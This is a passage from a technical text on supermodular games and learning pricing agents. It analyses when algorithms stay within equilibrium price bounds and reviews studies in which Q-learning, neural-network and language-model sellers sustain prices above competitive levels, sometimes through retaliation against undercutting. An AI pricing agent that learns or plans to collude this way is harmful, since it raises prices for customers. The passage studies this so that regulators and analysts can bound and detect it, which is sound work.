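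The analyst should remove unreasonable choices before applying this test. A pricing agent with a cost of 2 fails it at a price of 0, because a higher rival price brings in more customers and the agent loses money on each one. After one round of elimination, the lowest price left is 6, and the agent passes. Customers do worst at the upper bound on prices, so to protect them a regulator needs to rule out the agents' highest beliefs about each other's costs. Ruling out the lowest beliefs would only raise the lower bound.

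Agents could usually do better together than they do in even their best equilibrium. Two sellers whose costs are both known to be 2 earn 100 each at the equilibrium price of 12, but would earn 110 each if both charged 13. Milgrom and Roberts note that this is typical of smooth games in which agents benefit from one another's higher choices and the greatest equilibrium is below the permitted maximum. Sellers therefore have a reason to look for ways to keep prices above the upper bound.

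In a development race, a faster rival makes each developer worse off, so the developers themselves prefer the lower bound on speed. In the message-format game, both agents prefer the upper bound. The risk there is that neither adopts the format, so a subsidy for adoption helps only if it is large enough to raise the lower bound.

When some agents gain from higher choices and others lose, the best equilibrium for one group is the worst for the other. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of two firms that can each drill an exploratory oil well, where the firm that drills early gives the other free information. The two agents that can check a shared dataset are in the same position. In either equilibrium without randomisation, the agent that checks gets 6 and the one that doesn't gets 10, so each prefers the equilibrium in which the other checks.

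## Which learning algorithms end up inside the bounds

An AI agent can learn to set prices without reasoning about what its rival is thinking. It tries some prices, sees what they earn, and charges the profitable ones more often. Elimination removes a choice only if some alternative earns more whichever of their remaining choices the rivals make, so a learner also has a reason to drop it. Whether it does depends on its learning algorithm, and some algorithms take so long to drop such choices that the bounds are of little practical use.

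### Learners that respond to recent play

Milgrom and Roberts define a broad class of learning processes called adaptive dynamics. An agent's choice is justified by the others' play since a date T if no single alternative would have done better against every combination of choices within the others' ranges of play since T. For example, if two rivals charged 2 and 5 in one period and 3 and 4 in another, the range is 2 to 3 for the first rival and 4 to 5 for the second. A third seller may therefore respond to prices of 3 and 5, even though they never occurred together. A process is adaptive if, for any date T, there is a later date after which every agent's choice is either justified by the others' play since T or lies between choices that are.

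The class includes Bayesian learning, best response to the previous round, and fictitious play, in which each agent best responds to the frequencies of the others' past choices. By Theorem 8, in a supermodular game, for every k, all choices after some date lie in the interval left by k rounds of elimination. For two pricing agents with costs of 2, these are the narrowing intervals computed earlier, so the agents' prices approach 12. If the agents have finitely many options, their choices eventually stay between the least and greatest equilibria.

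The proof is by induction. Suppose that after some date T all choices lie in the interval left by k − 1 rounds of removal. The others' play since T then lies in that interval, so after some later date every choice lies in the range of undominated responses to that interval. By the earlier argument for a single round, those responses all lie in the interval left by round k.

The theorem doesn't give these dates, and they can differ enormously between learning algorithms. Suppose both pricing agents start at 30. If each responds to the other's last price, their distance from 12 halves every round, and they are within a cent after 11 revisions. Under fictitious play, each responds to the average of all the other's past prices, so the high early prices keep later ones high, and getting within a cent takes about a million rounds. With a response slope of b, the distance after t rounds of fictitious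 play is roughly proportional to 1/t^(1 − b). Cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds if the slope is 0.5, and 10 billion times as many if it is 0.9.

Learners that experiment need an exception, because a price tried at random may have no justification. Milgrom and Roberts consider agents that keep experimenting forever, but only at isolated dates. If there are finitely many choices, play almost surely ends up inside the bounds except on those dates. Agents that explore at a constant rate can shift the outcome slightly. For example, if each pricing agent picks a random price between 0 and 30 in 1% of rounds, and otherwise best responds to the other's average price, they settle on 12.03 instead of 12.

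Some evidence suggests that complementarity helps people learn too. In a laboratory experiment published in 2004, Yan Chen and Robert Gazzale varied how strongly players' choices reinforced one another. Play converged to equilibrium much better in games that were supermodular, or nearly so, than in games far below the threshold for supermodularity. But increasing the reinforcement from just below the threshold to the threshold made no significant difference to convergence, and neither did increasing it far beyond the threshold.

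### Learning makes beliefs about costs less important

Milgrom and Roberts point out that adaptive learners don't need to know their competitors' payoffs, or even how many competitors there are. They can experiment and choose whatever does best on average. If the same agents meet repeatedly and their costs stay fixed, their play approaches the bounds for their actual costs, as if everyone had known those costs from the start.

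Those bounds may lie outside the ones computed from belief sets. Suppose one pricing agent has a cost of 2 and the other a cost of 4. They learn to charge about 12.67 and 13.33. But in the main pricing example's belief set, a rival's expected cost is at most 3, which gives the first agent an upper bound of 12.5. That bound applies to a single choice made before any learning. The largest belief set gives an upper bound of 13, which still holds after learning because the set includes certainty about the rival's true cost. An analyst who expects the same agents to meet many times should therefore use the largest set.

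Smaller belief sets can still be useful if each agent meets a new rival from a large population every round. The agent then learns the population's average price. If the population's distribution of costs is in the belief set, the bounds for the pricing game hold in the long run.

Learning can also replace explicit coordination in a team whose members share one payoff. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the team's game is supermodular and has a single equilibrium, members who separately use adaptive learning reach the best outcome. If there are several equilibria, they may reach a worse one and remain there.

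### What no-regret learning allows

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned per round from the best fixed choice in hindsight. With a no-regret algorithm, this shortfall vanishes over time, whatever the other agents do. If all the agents use such algorithms, the long-run frequencies of their joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint distributions of play in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice.

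This condition allows play far outside the bounds. Suppose the two pricing agents with costs of 2 both charge 4 in odd rounds and 20 in even rounds. Each sells 10 units every time, so its profit alternates between 20 and 180 and averages 100. Its rival's average price is 12, so a fixed price of x would earn an average of

(x − 2) × (22 − x)

which is never more than 100. Neither agent has any regret. But 4 is always a worse price than 6, and the second round of elimination removes 20. Stopping sales at zero instead of letting them turn negative doesn't change this, because the best fixed price above 14 would then earn only 98.

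An algorithm can follow the alternating schedule and still have no regret against any opponent. It keeps to the schedule as long as its opponent does, and switches permanently to a standard no-regret method if the opponent deviates.

At least the average price is right in this example, as it always is with the linear demand formula. Adding the two agents' no-regret conditions shows that in any coarse correlated equilibrium both prices average 12 and always equal each other.

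There is no such protection under logit demand. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) studies the market from the earlier example of two logit sellers without costs, where the only equilibrium price is 2. Yet for any target above 2, there is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both sellers always charge at least the target. The sellers usually charge the target price and occasionally a much higher one, chosen so that both prices contribute equally to average profit.

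For example, with 100 buyers, both sellers could charge 4 in ten rounds out of eleven and 40 in the other. Each would earn about 364 per round on average, compared with 100 in the equilibrium. A seller that switched to a fixed price would do best at about 36, but would earn only about 322 because it would have almost no customers in ten rounds out of eleven. Some no-regret algorithms can produce any given coarse correlated equilibrium, so the no-regret property sets no upper bound on prices in this market.

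*Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) cites an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2013) of a coarse correlated equilibrium that consists entirely of dominated actions. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs no-regret algorithms that converge to equilibria of this kind. The algorithms are uncoupled, meaning that an agent's updates don't use the others' payoff functions. The equilibria can also be strong, meaning that every fixed choice would do strictly worse. In the alternating price example, by contrast, an agent could switch to a fixed price of 12 without losing anything. The algorithms were designed to show that such convergence is possible, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary no-regret learners behave this way.

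A stricter standard, no swap regret, does keep agents inside the bounds. Swap regret is how much an agent would have gained by picking a substitute for each of its choices and using it every time it made that choice, so an agent with no swap regret can't keep missing such gains. In the alternating example, charging 16 whenever the agent charged 20 would have raised its profit in those rounds from 180 to 196, and charging 8 whenever it charged 4 would have raised its profit in those rounds from 20 to 36.

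If no agent has swap regret in the long run, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, all of which lie inside the bounds. The agents may still never settle on one choice. Piliouras and colleagues show that play can remain chaotic even when swap regret falls at the best possible rate.

### When ordinary no-regret learning is enough

The stricter standard isn't necessary in some games of complements. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who pays several agents shares of a joint reward that is supermodular in their actions. If each agent only decides whether to act, no coarse correlated equilibrium gives the principal more than the best equilibrium without randomisation.

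The same argument shows that ordinary no-regret learning is enough in any supermodular game where each agent has two choices, low and high. Let S be the set of agents that ever choose high in a given coarse correlated equilibrium. In the rounds when an agent in S chooses high, it must do at least as well on average as it would with low, or it would do better by always choosing low. By increasing differences, its gain from choosing high is at least as large when all the others in S choose high too. Every agent in S is therefore willing to choose high if the others in S do, so by Tarski's theorem they all choose high in the greatest equilibrium. The corresponding argument for agents that ever choose low gives the lower bound. So no-regret learners deciding whether to adopt a message format will end up inside the bounds in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

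The guarantee can fail when agents have more choices. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the first agent can do either, both or neither of two tasks, which cost it 0.75 and 8.5. The second agent can do one task, at a cost of 0.25. The reward is 10 if all three tasks are done, 5.5 if only the first agent's two tasks are done, and at most 1 otherwise. The first agent receives 92.5% of the reward and the second receives one eighteenth.

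Doing both tasks is strictly dominated for the first agent, because it always does better with the easier task alone. Once both agents know this, eliminating further dominated strategies leaves only the outcome in which neither does anything. But in one coarse correlated equilibrium, they complete all three tasks 80% of the time and otherwise do nothing. The first agent breaks even in this equilibrium. If it committed to the easier task alone, it would lose 0.01 on average, because its effort would be wasted whenever the second agent did nothing. The principal earns about 0.16 on average, whereas no contract gives it a positive payoff in an equilibrium without randomisation.

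### How long elimination can take

An algorithm that eventually reaches the bounds can still stay outside them for a very long time. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2022) demonstrates this with a game called "diamond in the rough". Agents A and B each choose a number from 1 to K. A earns its own number if that is at most one higher than B's, and B earns its own number if that is no higher than A's. An agent whose number is too high loses c.

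Choosing 1 is dominated for A, because 2 is always safe and earns more. Once A stops choosing 1, B should stop too. Then 2 becomes dominated for A, and so on. After 2K − 2 steps, both agents choose K, which is also the best outcome for both.

This is slow for algorithms that don't forget past rounds. By the time A stops choosing 1, B's record counts heavily against choosing 2. B then needs enough rounds with A at 2 to outweigh that record, and A faces the same problem with 3. Each step therefore takes a multiple of the total time already passed.

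Wu and colleagues prove that this affects dual averaging algorithms, a broad family including fictitious play and multiplicative weights. Multiplicative weights gives each choice a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs. The result holds when learning rates never rise, there are K ≥ 3 numbers to choose from, and the penalty c is at least 3K². With probability at least one quarter, one of the agents gives its equilibrium choice zero probability throughout the first 3^(K − 2) rounds, which is about 387 million rounds when K is 20. This happens even if both agents see exactly what each choice would have earned on average.

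Very low swap regret doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose K and c are both 10. The best algorithm that Wu and colleagues could cite guarantees a swap regret of at most a billionth after 10 trillion rounds. But a joint distribution with that little regret might never include the equilibrium, and might give the agents at most half their equilibrium payoffs. In simulations, agents using no-swap-regret algorithms were still stuck on the first few numbers after 100 million rounds.

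The diamond game doesn't have increasing differences in its natural order, because an agent loses as much by going one too high as by going five too high. But learning can also be slow in games of complements. Suppose the game is made supermodular by paying an agent that goes too high its own number minus c times the excess. Under fictitious play, if both agents start at 1, A moves to 2 immediately, B follows at about round c, A moves to 3 at about round c², and B follows at about round c³. If K and c are both 10, B reaches 10 after about 10^17 rounds. Agents that respond only to each other's last choice get there in 18 rounds. Theorem 8 covers both pairs of agents, but its guarantee has no practical value for the pair using fictitious play.

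### Algorithms that eliminate faster

The solution proposed by Wu and colleagues is to give old payoffs less and less weight. Their algorithm, Exp3-DH, modifies Exp3, a standard method for agents that see only the payoff of the choice they made. After t rounds, it multiplies the payoff from round τ by (τ/t)^β. If β is 18, for example, a payoff from halfway through the history has a weight of about four millionths. When every agent uses this algorithm with suitable settings, all iteratively dominated choices become very unlikely within a polynomial number of rounds, with high probability. This holds for the agents' current behaviour, not just their average over time.

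The main term in the guarantee shows why forgetting helps. Let Δ be the smallest payoff gap between an eliminated choice and whatever dominates it. Each step of elimination multiplies the elapsed time by about

(1 + 8/Δ)^(1/(1 + β))

In the diamond game with K = c = 10, Δ is 0.1 after scaling the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1. With β = 18, each step multiplies the time by about 1.26. Without forgetting, the same formula would give a factor of 81.

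Wang and colleagues found a faster procedure that can start from any combination of choices. In each stage, every agent tries each of its choices many times against the others' choices from the previous stage, and keeps the one with the highest average payoff. A best response to choices that survive l rounds of elimination survives at least l + 1 rounds, so the agents' choices are guaranteed to survive one more round with each stage.

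With N agents, A choices each and L rounds of elimination, the procedure needs about LNA/Δ² trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the same diamond game and a 1% chance of failure, the explicit formula gives about 24 million trials. Wang and colleagues then use the procedure's result as the starting point for no-regret algorithms that avoid iteratively dominated choices throughout. These algorithms need about NA/ε² further trials to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with regret of at most ε, and about NA²/min(ε², Δ²) to find an approximate correlated equilibrium.

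These methods are better suited to agents under common control than to rivals. The agents take turns exploring while the others hold their strategies fixed. They don't have to communicate during the game, but someone has to arrange the schedule beforehand, and competing sellers have little reason to accept one. Exp3-DH needs no schedule, but every agent has to use the algorithm. Wang and colleagues point out that it has no regret guarantee, so an owner who cares about performance against unfamiliar opponents might not choose it.

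### Domination-avoiding agents

Nisan and Zerah require only that an agent, whatever algorithm it uses, learn to avoid choices that have almost always been worse than some alternative. One choice is δ-empirically dominated by another up to round t if it did at least as well as the other in at most δt of those rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for every ε above 0, there is some δ above 0 such that, in any sufficiently long run, the expected share of rounds in which it makes a δ-empirically dominated choice is at most ε. This must hold against any opponent.

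The agents that alternate between 4 and 20 don't meet this definition. In every round, a price of 6 would have beaten 4 and a price of 13 would have beaten 20, so a domination-avoiding agent would have to give up both 4 and 20. A no-regret algorithm can still alternate between them, because regret compares an agent's total profit with what a single fixed price would have earned, and the profitable rounds at 20 make up for the poor rounds at 4.

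The main theorem covers any finite game in which every agent is domination-avoiding. If repeated removal of strictly dominated choices eliminates a choice, the share of rounds in which agents make that choice tends to zero. Suppose a choice is worse than some alternative against everything the other agents continue to do in a non-vanishing share of rounds. It can then do as well as the alternative only in rounds when the others do something they have almost stopped doing, so it becomes empirically dominated and a domination-avoiding agent has to give it up. Repeating this argument eliminates every choice that the removal procedure does.

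The theorem uses dominance by a single choice, as Milgrom and Roberts do. Together, the two results imply that in any finite supermodular game, domination-avoiding agents play between the least and greatest equilibria in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Many standard algorithms qualify:

- Mean-based algorithms, which almost never make choices whose total past payoff is well behind that of another choice. These include fictitious play, and also multiplicative weights, Exp3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader (which picks the choice with the best past total after adding random noise) when they restart over periods of doubling length.
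- Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that declines over time in a standard way, although this version isn't mean-based.
- Every algorithm with no swap regret.
- Agents that run a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each of finitely many situations, such as each pair of prices in the previous round.

The proofs for these algorithms assume that, in any round, the payoffs from two choices are either equal or differ by at least some fixed amount. This is always true in a finite game with fixed payoffs, but it may fail if demand fluctuates randomly.

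Nisan and Zerah also prove that, for two identical sellers facing logit demand, elimination leaves only prices within 2ε of the competitive equilibrium if the gaps between permitted prices are at most ε. Two such sellers with no costs, setting prices in whole cents, would therefore end up between 1.98 and 2.02 if both were domination-avoiding, but could charge at least 4 forever if they merely had no regret.

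The simulations in the paper use a version in which buyers can also leave the market. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92, and each seller chooses from 15 prices. Over a million rounds, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader both converged to the competitive price. This fits the theorem, though the theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. Multiplicative weights and fictitious play are domination-avoiding, and both can take exponentially long in the diamond game.

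The guarantee also requires every agent to be domination-avoiding. If a pricing agent with a cost of 2 is domination-avoiding but its rival is not, the rival might charge anything from 0 to 30. We can then be sure only that the first agent will almost always charge between 6 and 21, the range left by one round of elimination. An analyst who can inspect one company's agent but not its competitor's should use this wider range.

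An agent with memory can still be domination-avoiding, for example by learning separately for each recent pair of prices. But an agent that gives up profit now to influence later rounds may keep making choices that look worse in every round considered on its own. Q-learning pricing agents that condition on past prices can do this, and in the same simulated market their prices settled above the competitive price.

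## Agents that react to past play

A pricing agent that meets the same rival every day can charge 30 and plan to switch to 12 forever if either of them charges any other price. It is then choosing a rule that sets a price for every possible history. For two agents with known costs of 2, the single-round bound puts each price at exactly 12, which earns each of them 100. That bound fails once agents can use such rules.

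### What a threat can support

If both agents use the rule, each charges 30, sells 10 units and earns 280 per round. The best deviation is to charge 21, the one-round best response to 30. It earns 19 × 19 = 361 once, followed by 100 in every later round. Whether this pays depends on the discount factor δ, the weight an agent gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping to 30 is at least as good if

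280 / (1 − δ) ≥ 361 + 100δ / (1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ 81/261, or about 0.31. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the agents meet again, so they could hold the price at 30 even if each meeting had a two-in-three chance of being their last. The threat is credible because an agent that expects its rival to charge 12 does best to charge 12 too. Smaller increases require less patience, since the same calculation for a price of 12 + x gives δ ≥ x/(40 + x). A price of 13 requires a discount factor of only about 0.02.

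Threats can also hold prices down. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the rule is that both agents charge 4, but charge 0 for one round after either breaks the rule. Each earns 20 in a normal round and loses 20 in a punishment round. An agent that charges 8 instead of 4 gains 16 once, but the punishment costs it 40 in the next round, or 36 after discounting. Refusing to take part in the punishment gains at most 36 and leads to another punishment, which also costs 36 after discounting. Neither agent gains by breaking the rule, so the one-round bound fails at its lower end as well as its upper end.

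If both agents know which round is the last, both charge 12 in that round whatever has happened before. No threat can then work in the round before it, so they charge 12 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But few owners would tell an agent the exact date of its last sale.

The one-round bound is still roughly right if the future matters very little. Suppose that, after any history, all remaining prices lie within w of 12. In each later round, an agent can then secure at least (10 − w/2)² and can't earn more than (10 + w/2)², a difference of 20w. It will therefore give up at most 20wδ/(1 − δ) now to influence the future. Charging y more or less than the one-round best response costs y², so the agent's price must lie within

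w/2 + √(20wδ / (1 − δ))

of 12. Repeating the argument shrinks w towards 80δ/(1 − δ). With a discount factor of 0.01, prices stay between about 11.2 and 12.8. Above about 0.18, the argument no longer rules out even the cap of 30. Agents that reprice every hour have discount factors very close to 1.

One could also apply the theory to the rules themselves, ranking one rule above another if it sets a price at least as high after every history. Under this ranking, "always charge 12" is the lowest of three rules, the threat to switch from 30 to 12 is in the middle, and "always charge 30" is the highest. If δ is above 0.31, an agent's best opening price is 12 against the lowest rule, 30 against the middle one and 21 against the highest. Because the best opening price rises and then falls, the rules aren't complements, even though the prices are complements in every round.

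### Learned prices above the bound

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) started the current debate about whether software can learn to collude without instructions. Its simulations had two sellers that used Q-learning. This method keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates one entry per round. Each seller had a unit cost of 1, faced logit demand, and chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each also saw both prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible situations and 15²²⁵ possible pricing rules. The discount factor was 0.95, and random exploration faded out over time.

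In the same market, Nisan and Zerah's simulated learners without memory converged to the competitive price of 1.473, which is also the one-round bound, apart from rounding to the price grid. The Q-learning sellers instead ended up with about 85% of the extra profit available at the monopoly price of 1.925, which maximises their joint profit. If both charged the same price, they would need to charge about 1.77, or 20% above the bound, to earn that profit.

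The result is easy to reproduce. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market, and the sellers' prices averaged about 1.775.

Critics have objected that Q-learning needs around a million rounds, which is more than a century if prices change every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced it with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks instead of a table, so each observation also updates the estimates for nearby prices. Sellers using this method reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds, or six years of hourly changes. Their profits exceeded the competitive level by an average of about 30% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. A common price of about 1.56, which is 6% above the bound, would give the same profit.

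That gain is modest. Sellers that picked prices at random from the permitted range would gain about 40%, because most of the range is above the competitive price. Sellers using another neural-network method, proximal policy optimisation, passed 80%, equivalent to a common price of at least 1.74, in about 5,000 rounds, but they charged high prices whatever their rivals did.

Real markets are harder to compare with a bound because outsiders rarely know costs and demand well enough to compute one. Frick describes a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors adopted pricing software, but didn't change significantly when only one station did. This fits the simulations, though we can't infer from it what the software had learned.

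### Markets of language models

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put language models in charge of four sellers in a larger version of the same market. The models came from the cheapest tier of each of four providers, with reasoning set as low as possible. Each seller was told its cost, the number of sellers, the price limits of 0 and 5, and that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. It saw the last 20 rounds of prices and of its own sales and profits, but never the demand formula. Sellers could communicate only through their prices.

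With four sellers, the one-round bound is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 of 200 rounds, with 20 runs per market. The profit gain is 0% at the competitive equilibrium and 100% at the monopoly price.

| Models in the market | Average price | Distance above the bound | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.58 | 79% |
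| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.18 | 24% |
| GPT | 2.62 | 1.29 | −15% |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.75 | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.49 | 73% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.23 | 33% |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.73 | 35% |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | 0.22 | −4% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.22 | −11% |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.08 | 2% |

The average price was above the bound in every market, but individual runs varied widely. Half the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price, and prices in two GPT runs fell below cost. In 14 of 20 GPT runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and customers left, so GPT's negative profit gain doesn't mean that its sellers competed hard.

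Four Gemini runs are especially hard to explain as collusion. All four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning about 0.03 each per round, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned 0.54 until the others reacted. Even if they had all matched the cut, each would have earned 0.18, so the threat of being matched gave them no reason to stay at 3.00. The sellers apparently never discovered this, and in their notes they called the situation a stable cooperative equilibrium.

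Sellers that raise prices don't necessarily profit most. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep the price high, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek because they charged slightly less and took more of the customers. The market with one seller per model came closest to the bound. Lee reports that it was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market (p = 0.017). The difference is not significant after the paper's own correction for testing seven mixtures (p = 0.117), so mixing providers is a doubtful safeguard.

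### Why prices stay high

Researchers disagree about whether retaliation, correlated experimentation or incomplete learning keeps these prices high. The answer matters for bounds because each mechanism violates a different assumption.

Retaliation violates the assumption that agents choose once without seeing what the others chose, even if the agents otherwise reason perfectly, as in the example with a price of 30. Calvano and colleagues support this explanation by forcing one seller to undercut for a single round. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then returned to their old level.

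Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with learning switched off. Undercutting for one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the retaliation theory predicts. But forcing a seller to *raise* its price also made the rival cut its own, usually to about 1.51. In nine pairs out of ten, the two fixed rules led back to the same prices from all 225 situations, so prices would have returned to a high level after any disturbance.

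They also calculated each seller's best plan against its partner's fixed rule. Switching to this plan would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both sellers were already best responding in only one of the 1,024 pairs. In five pairs trained until their rules stopped changing, the average gain was still 10.4%. So the sellers' reactions deter a single undercut followed by a return to the old rule, but not a seller that plans ahead.

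Frick found that a one-round undercut was unprofitable in 36% of tests and describes the high prices in those cases as mutual best responses. In the same kind of test, undercutting was unprofitable far more often for the Q-learning sellers, yet their strategies were almost never mutual best responses. This weakens Frick's evidence for retaliation too.

Incomplete learning breaks the assumption that agents best respond to their rivals' actual behaviour. As exploration fades, sellers stop trying the prices that would reveal a better plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso favour this explanation and suggest that the outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each seller is right about what happens but wrong about what would happen if it acted differently. If so, the sellers might still be best responding to their beliefs, and a bound on the whole repeated game would cover them, although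 it would rule out very little.

Several experiments support this view. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different training runs, the average price fell from two-thirds to about one-eighth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A seller that had learned a general rule for punishing undercutting should have kept more of its advantage. They also tested sellers against an opponent that charged a high price until somebody undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of sellers had undercut it. The table of prices could have held a punishment rule, because the researchers wrote two by hand and both worked. They also cite John Asker and colleagues, who found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted sellers learned what their other prices would have earned.

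Correlated experimentation breaks the assumption that an agent knows how its own payoff depends on everyone's choices. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand from their own prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. In one of their examples, each of two sellers has no costs and sells, on average,

2.5 − p + 0.4r

units at a price of p against a rival price of r. The one-round bound is about 1.56, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 2.08.

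If the rival's price has tended to rise whenever the seller's did, the seller will have lost few customers by raising its price, and will wrongly conclude that buyers barely care what it charges. Without either seller threatening the other, both settle at 2.08, a third above the bound, if their prices have always moved up and down together by the same amount, and at 1.56 if the movements have been unrelated.

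Wu and Zeevi prove that each seller's average price settles when exploration fades, but the level depends on chance. Some of their simulations ended near 1.56, some near 2.08 and the rest in between. If both sellers make independent random changes forever, prices converge to 1.56, apart from those changes. Long-run prices also clustered around the competitive level when one seller explored much more than the other, so the high prices depended on the sellers exploring in similar ways.

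The remedy depends on which of the three explanations applies. If retaliation is the cause, hiding rivals' past prices should restore the one-round bound. If the sellers are learning from correlated experiments, hiding those prices could make things worse by removing the information that would correct their estimates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe earlier work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which sellers that saw only their own last price kept prices high even with unfamiliar partners. Having each seller keep exploring independently is more promising for both learning problems, but it costs the sellers money and wouldn't stop agents that deliberately punish one another.

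The behaviour of language models may have more than one explanation. In the first 30 rounds of Lee's experiments, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own prices, but after that they did so only about a fifth of the time. Early retaliation could have taught rivals to be careful, though the runs that stayed at 3.00 look much more like incomplete learning.

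### When owners choose the algorithm

Companies choose their pricing agents, and a choice that looks harmless can change the bound. Suppose one of the two sellers with a cost of 2 reprices once a week and the other reprices every minute. The fast agent responds to a slow price of s with 6 + s/2. The slow agent's profit is therefore

(s − 2) × (16 − s/2)

which is highest at s = 17. The fast agent then charges 14.5. The slow seller earns 112.5 and the fast one 156.25, compared with 100 each when they choose at the same time. Both prices are above the one-round bound of 12 even though both agents are best responding and neither is making threats.

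Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay analysed this kind of competition in 2023. According to Lee's summary, prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. Assuming that two agents of equal speed return to a price of 12, each owner in the example wants a fast agent if the other's is slow and a slow agent if the other's is fast. The speeds are therefore substitutes even though the prices are complements.

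An owner can also commit its agent to a rule for responding to the rival's price. If an agent always matches its rival's price immediately, the rival sells 10 units at any price, so it charges 30. Rohit Lamba and Sergey Zhuk (2026) study a game in which owners choose such rules, and find that prices can rise above the competitive level and stay there.

A rival can also exploit a learning agent if it understands how the agent learns. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) explains that any reasonable learner facing a fixed choice eventually best responds to it. A rival could therefore charge 17 forever and earn about 112.5 per round in the example. It can do even better against some ordinary no-regret learners by varying its choices, but not against an agent with no swap regret. This gives an owner worried about manipulation a reason to choose that stricter kind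 of algorithm.

Owners' incentives sometimes favour competition. In Wu and Zeevi's market, each seller earns more in the long run by taking its rivals' prices into account, whatever the others do. If every owner does this, prices converge to the competitive level. An owner that hopes to profit from ignoring its rivals is therefore relying on the other owners to ignore theirs too.

In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026), owners choose how quickly their agents learn. Each agent can charge only a high or a low price, and the low price earns more whatever the rival charges. Removing dominated choices therefore leaves only the low price, and learning always reaches it. But the owners care about the profits their agents earn while they are still learning.

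In the paper's example, each seller earns 8 if both charge the high price and loses 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Charging the low price instead of the high one therefore gains a seller 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low, so the prices are complements. An agent that moves quickly to the low price gives its rival a stronger reason to follow, which shortens the profitable period for both. If both agents start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the owners' discount rate is 1, there is an equilibrium in which both learning rates are about 0.48.

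At that rate, the agents take about 2.5 units of time to reach the low price. More than 90% of the weight in the owners' discounted profits falls before then, so the long-run bound, though correct, covers only a small part of what the owners are trying to maximise. More patient owners choose even slower learners.

Complementarity alone doesn't guarantee this outcome. The paper's theorem also requires that a rival's switch to the low price cause a large enough loss, and it covers only certain starting points. If the prices are substitutes, faster learning is always better for an owner, so both owners choose the fastest rate available.

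### How far complementarity extends over time

The theory applies most easily to open-loop plans, which fix an agent's choice for every round in advance. With the pricing agents, each round's profit has increasing differences, and so does the discounted sum. An agent's own prices in different rounds don't interact, so the game is supermodular, and the bound is 12 in every round. The game is still supermodular if changing prices incurs a penalty of k(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)², because the penalty makes a high price in one round more attractive when the next round's price is high. But agents with open-loop plans can't react to a rival, so these plans suit agents that can't see one another's choices or must commit before seeing them.

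An agent using a Markov strategy can react only to a state that summarises how the past affects current payoffs, such as its stock or number of subscribers. In the plain pricing game, past prices don't affect current profits, so agents using Markov strategies would charge 12 in every round. Restricting agents to these strategies therefore rules out threats by assumption. The Q-learning sellers use past prices to choose new ones even though past prices don't directly affect profit.

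When there is a real state, complementarity within a round needn't carry over between rounds, so checking a single round isn't enough. Vives and Vravosinos give the example of two sellers that compete on price. If changing prices is costly, a higher price today leads the rival to charge more tomorrow. If changing output is costly instead, the prices are still complements within a round, but a rise in one seller's state today lowers its rival's state tomorrow.

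Some games with randomly changing states have a highest and a lowest Markov equilibrium. The conditions for this restrict how actions affect future states as well as current payoffs. For example, one set requires higher actions and states to make higher future states more likely, and each agent to benefit when the others' actions rise. The resulting bounds apply only to agents that ignore every part of the past that doesn't affect current payoffs.

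For more general sequential games, Echenique found in 2004 that complementarity is surprisingly rare. The natural definition of complementarity requires each player's payoff to satisfy ordinal versions of supermodularity and increasing differences in every part of the game. *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2×2 Games* (Feng and Sabarwal, 2019) shows why so few games meet this definition, using an example in which two players each choose a low or high action and their choices determine which of four further games they play.

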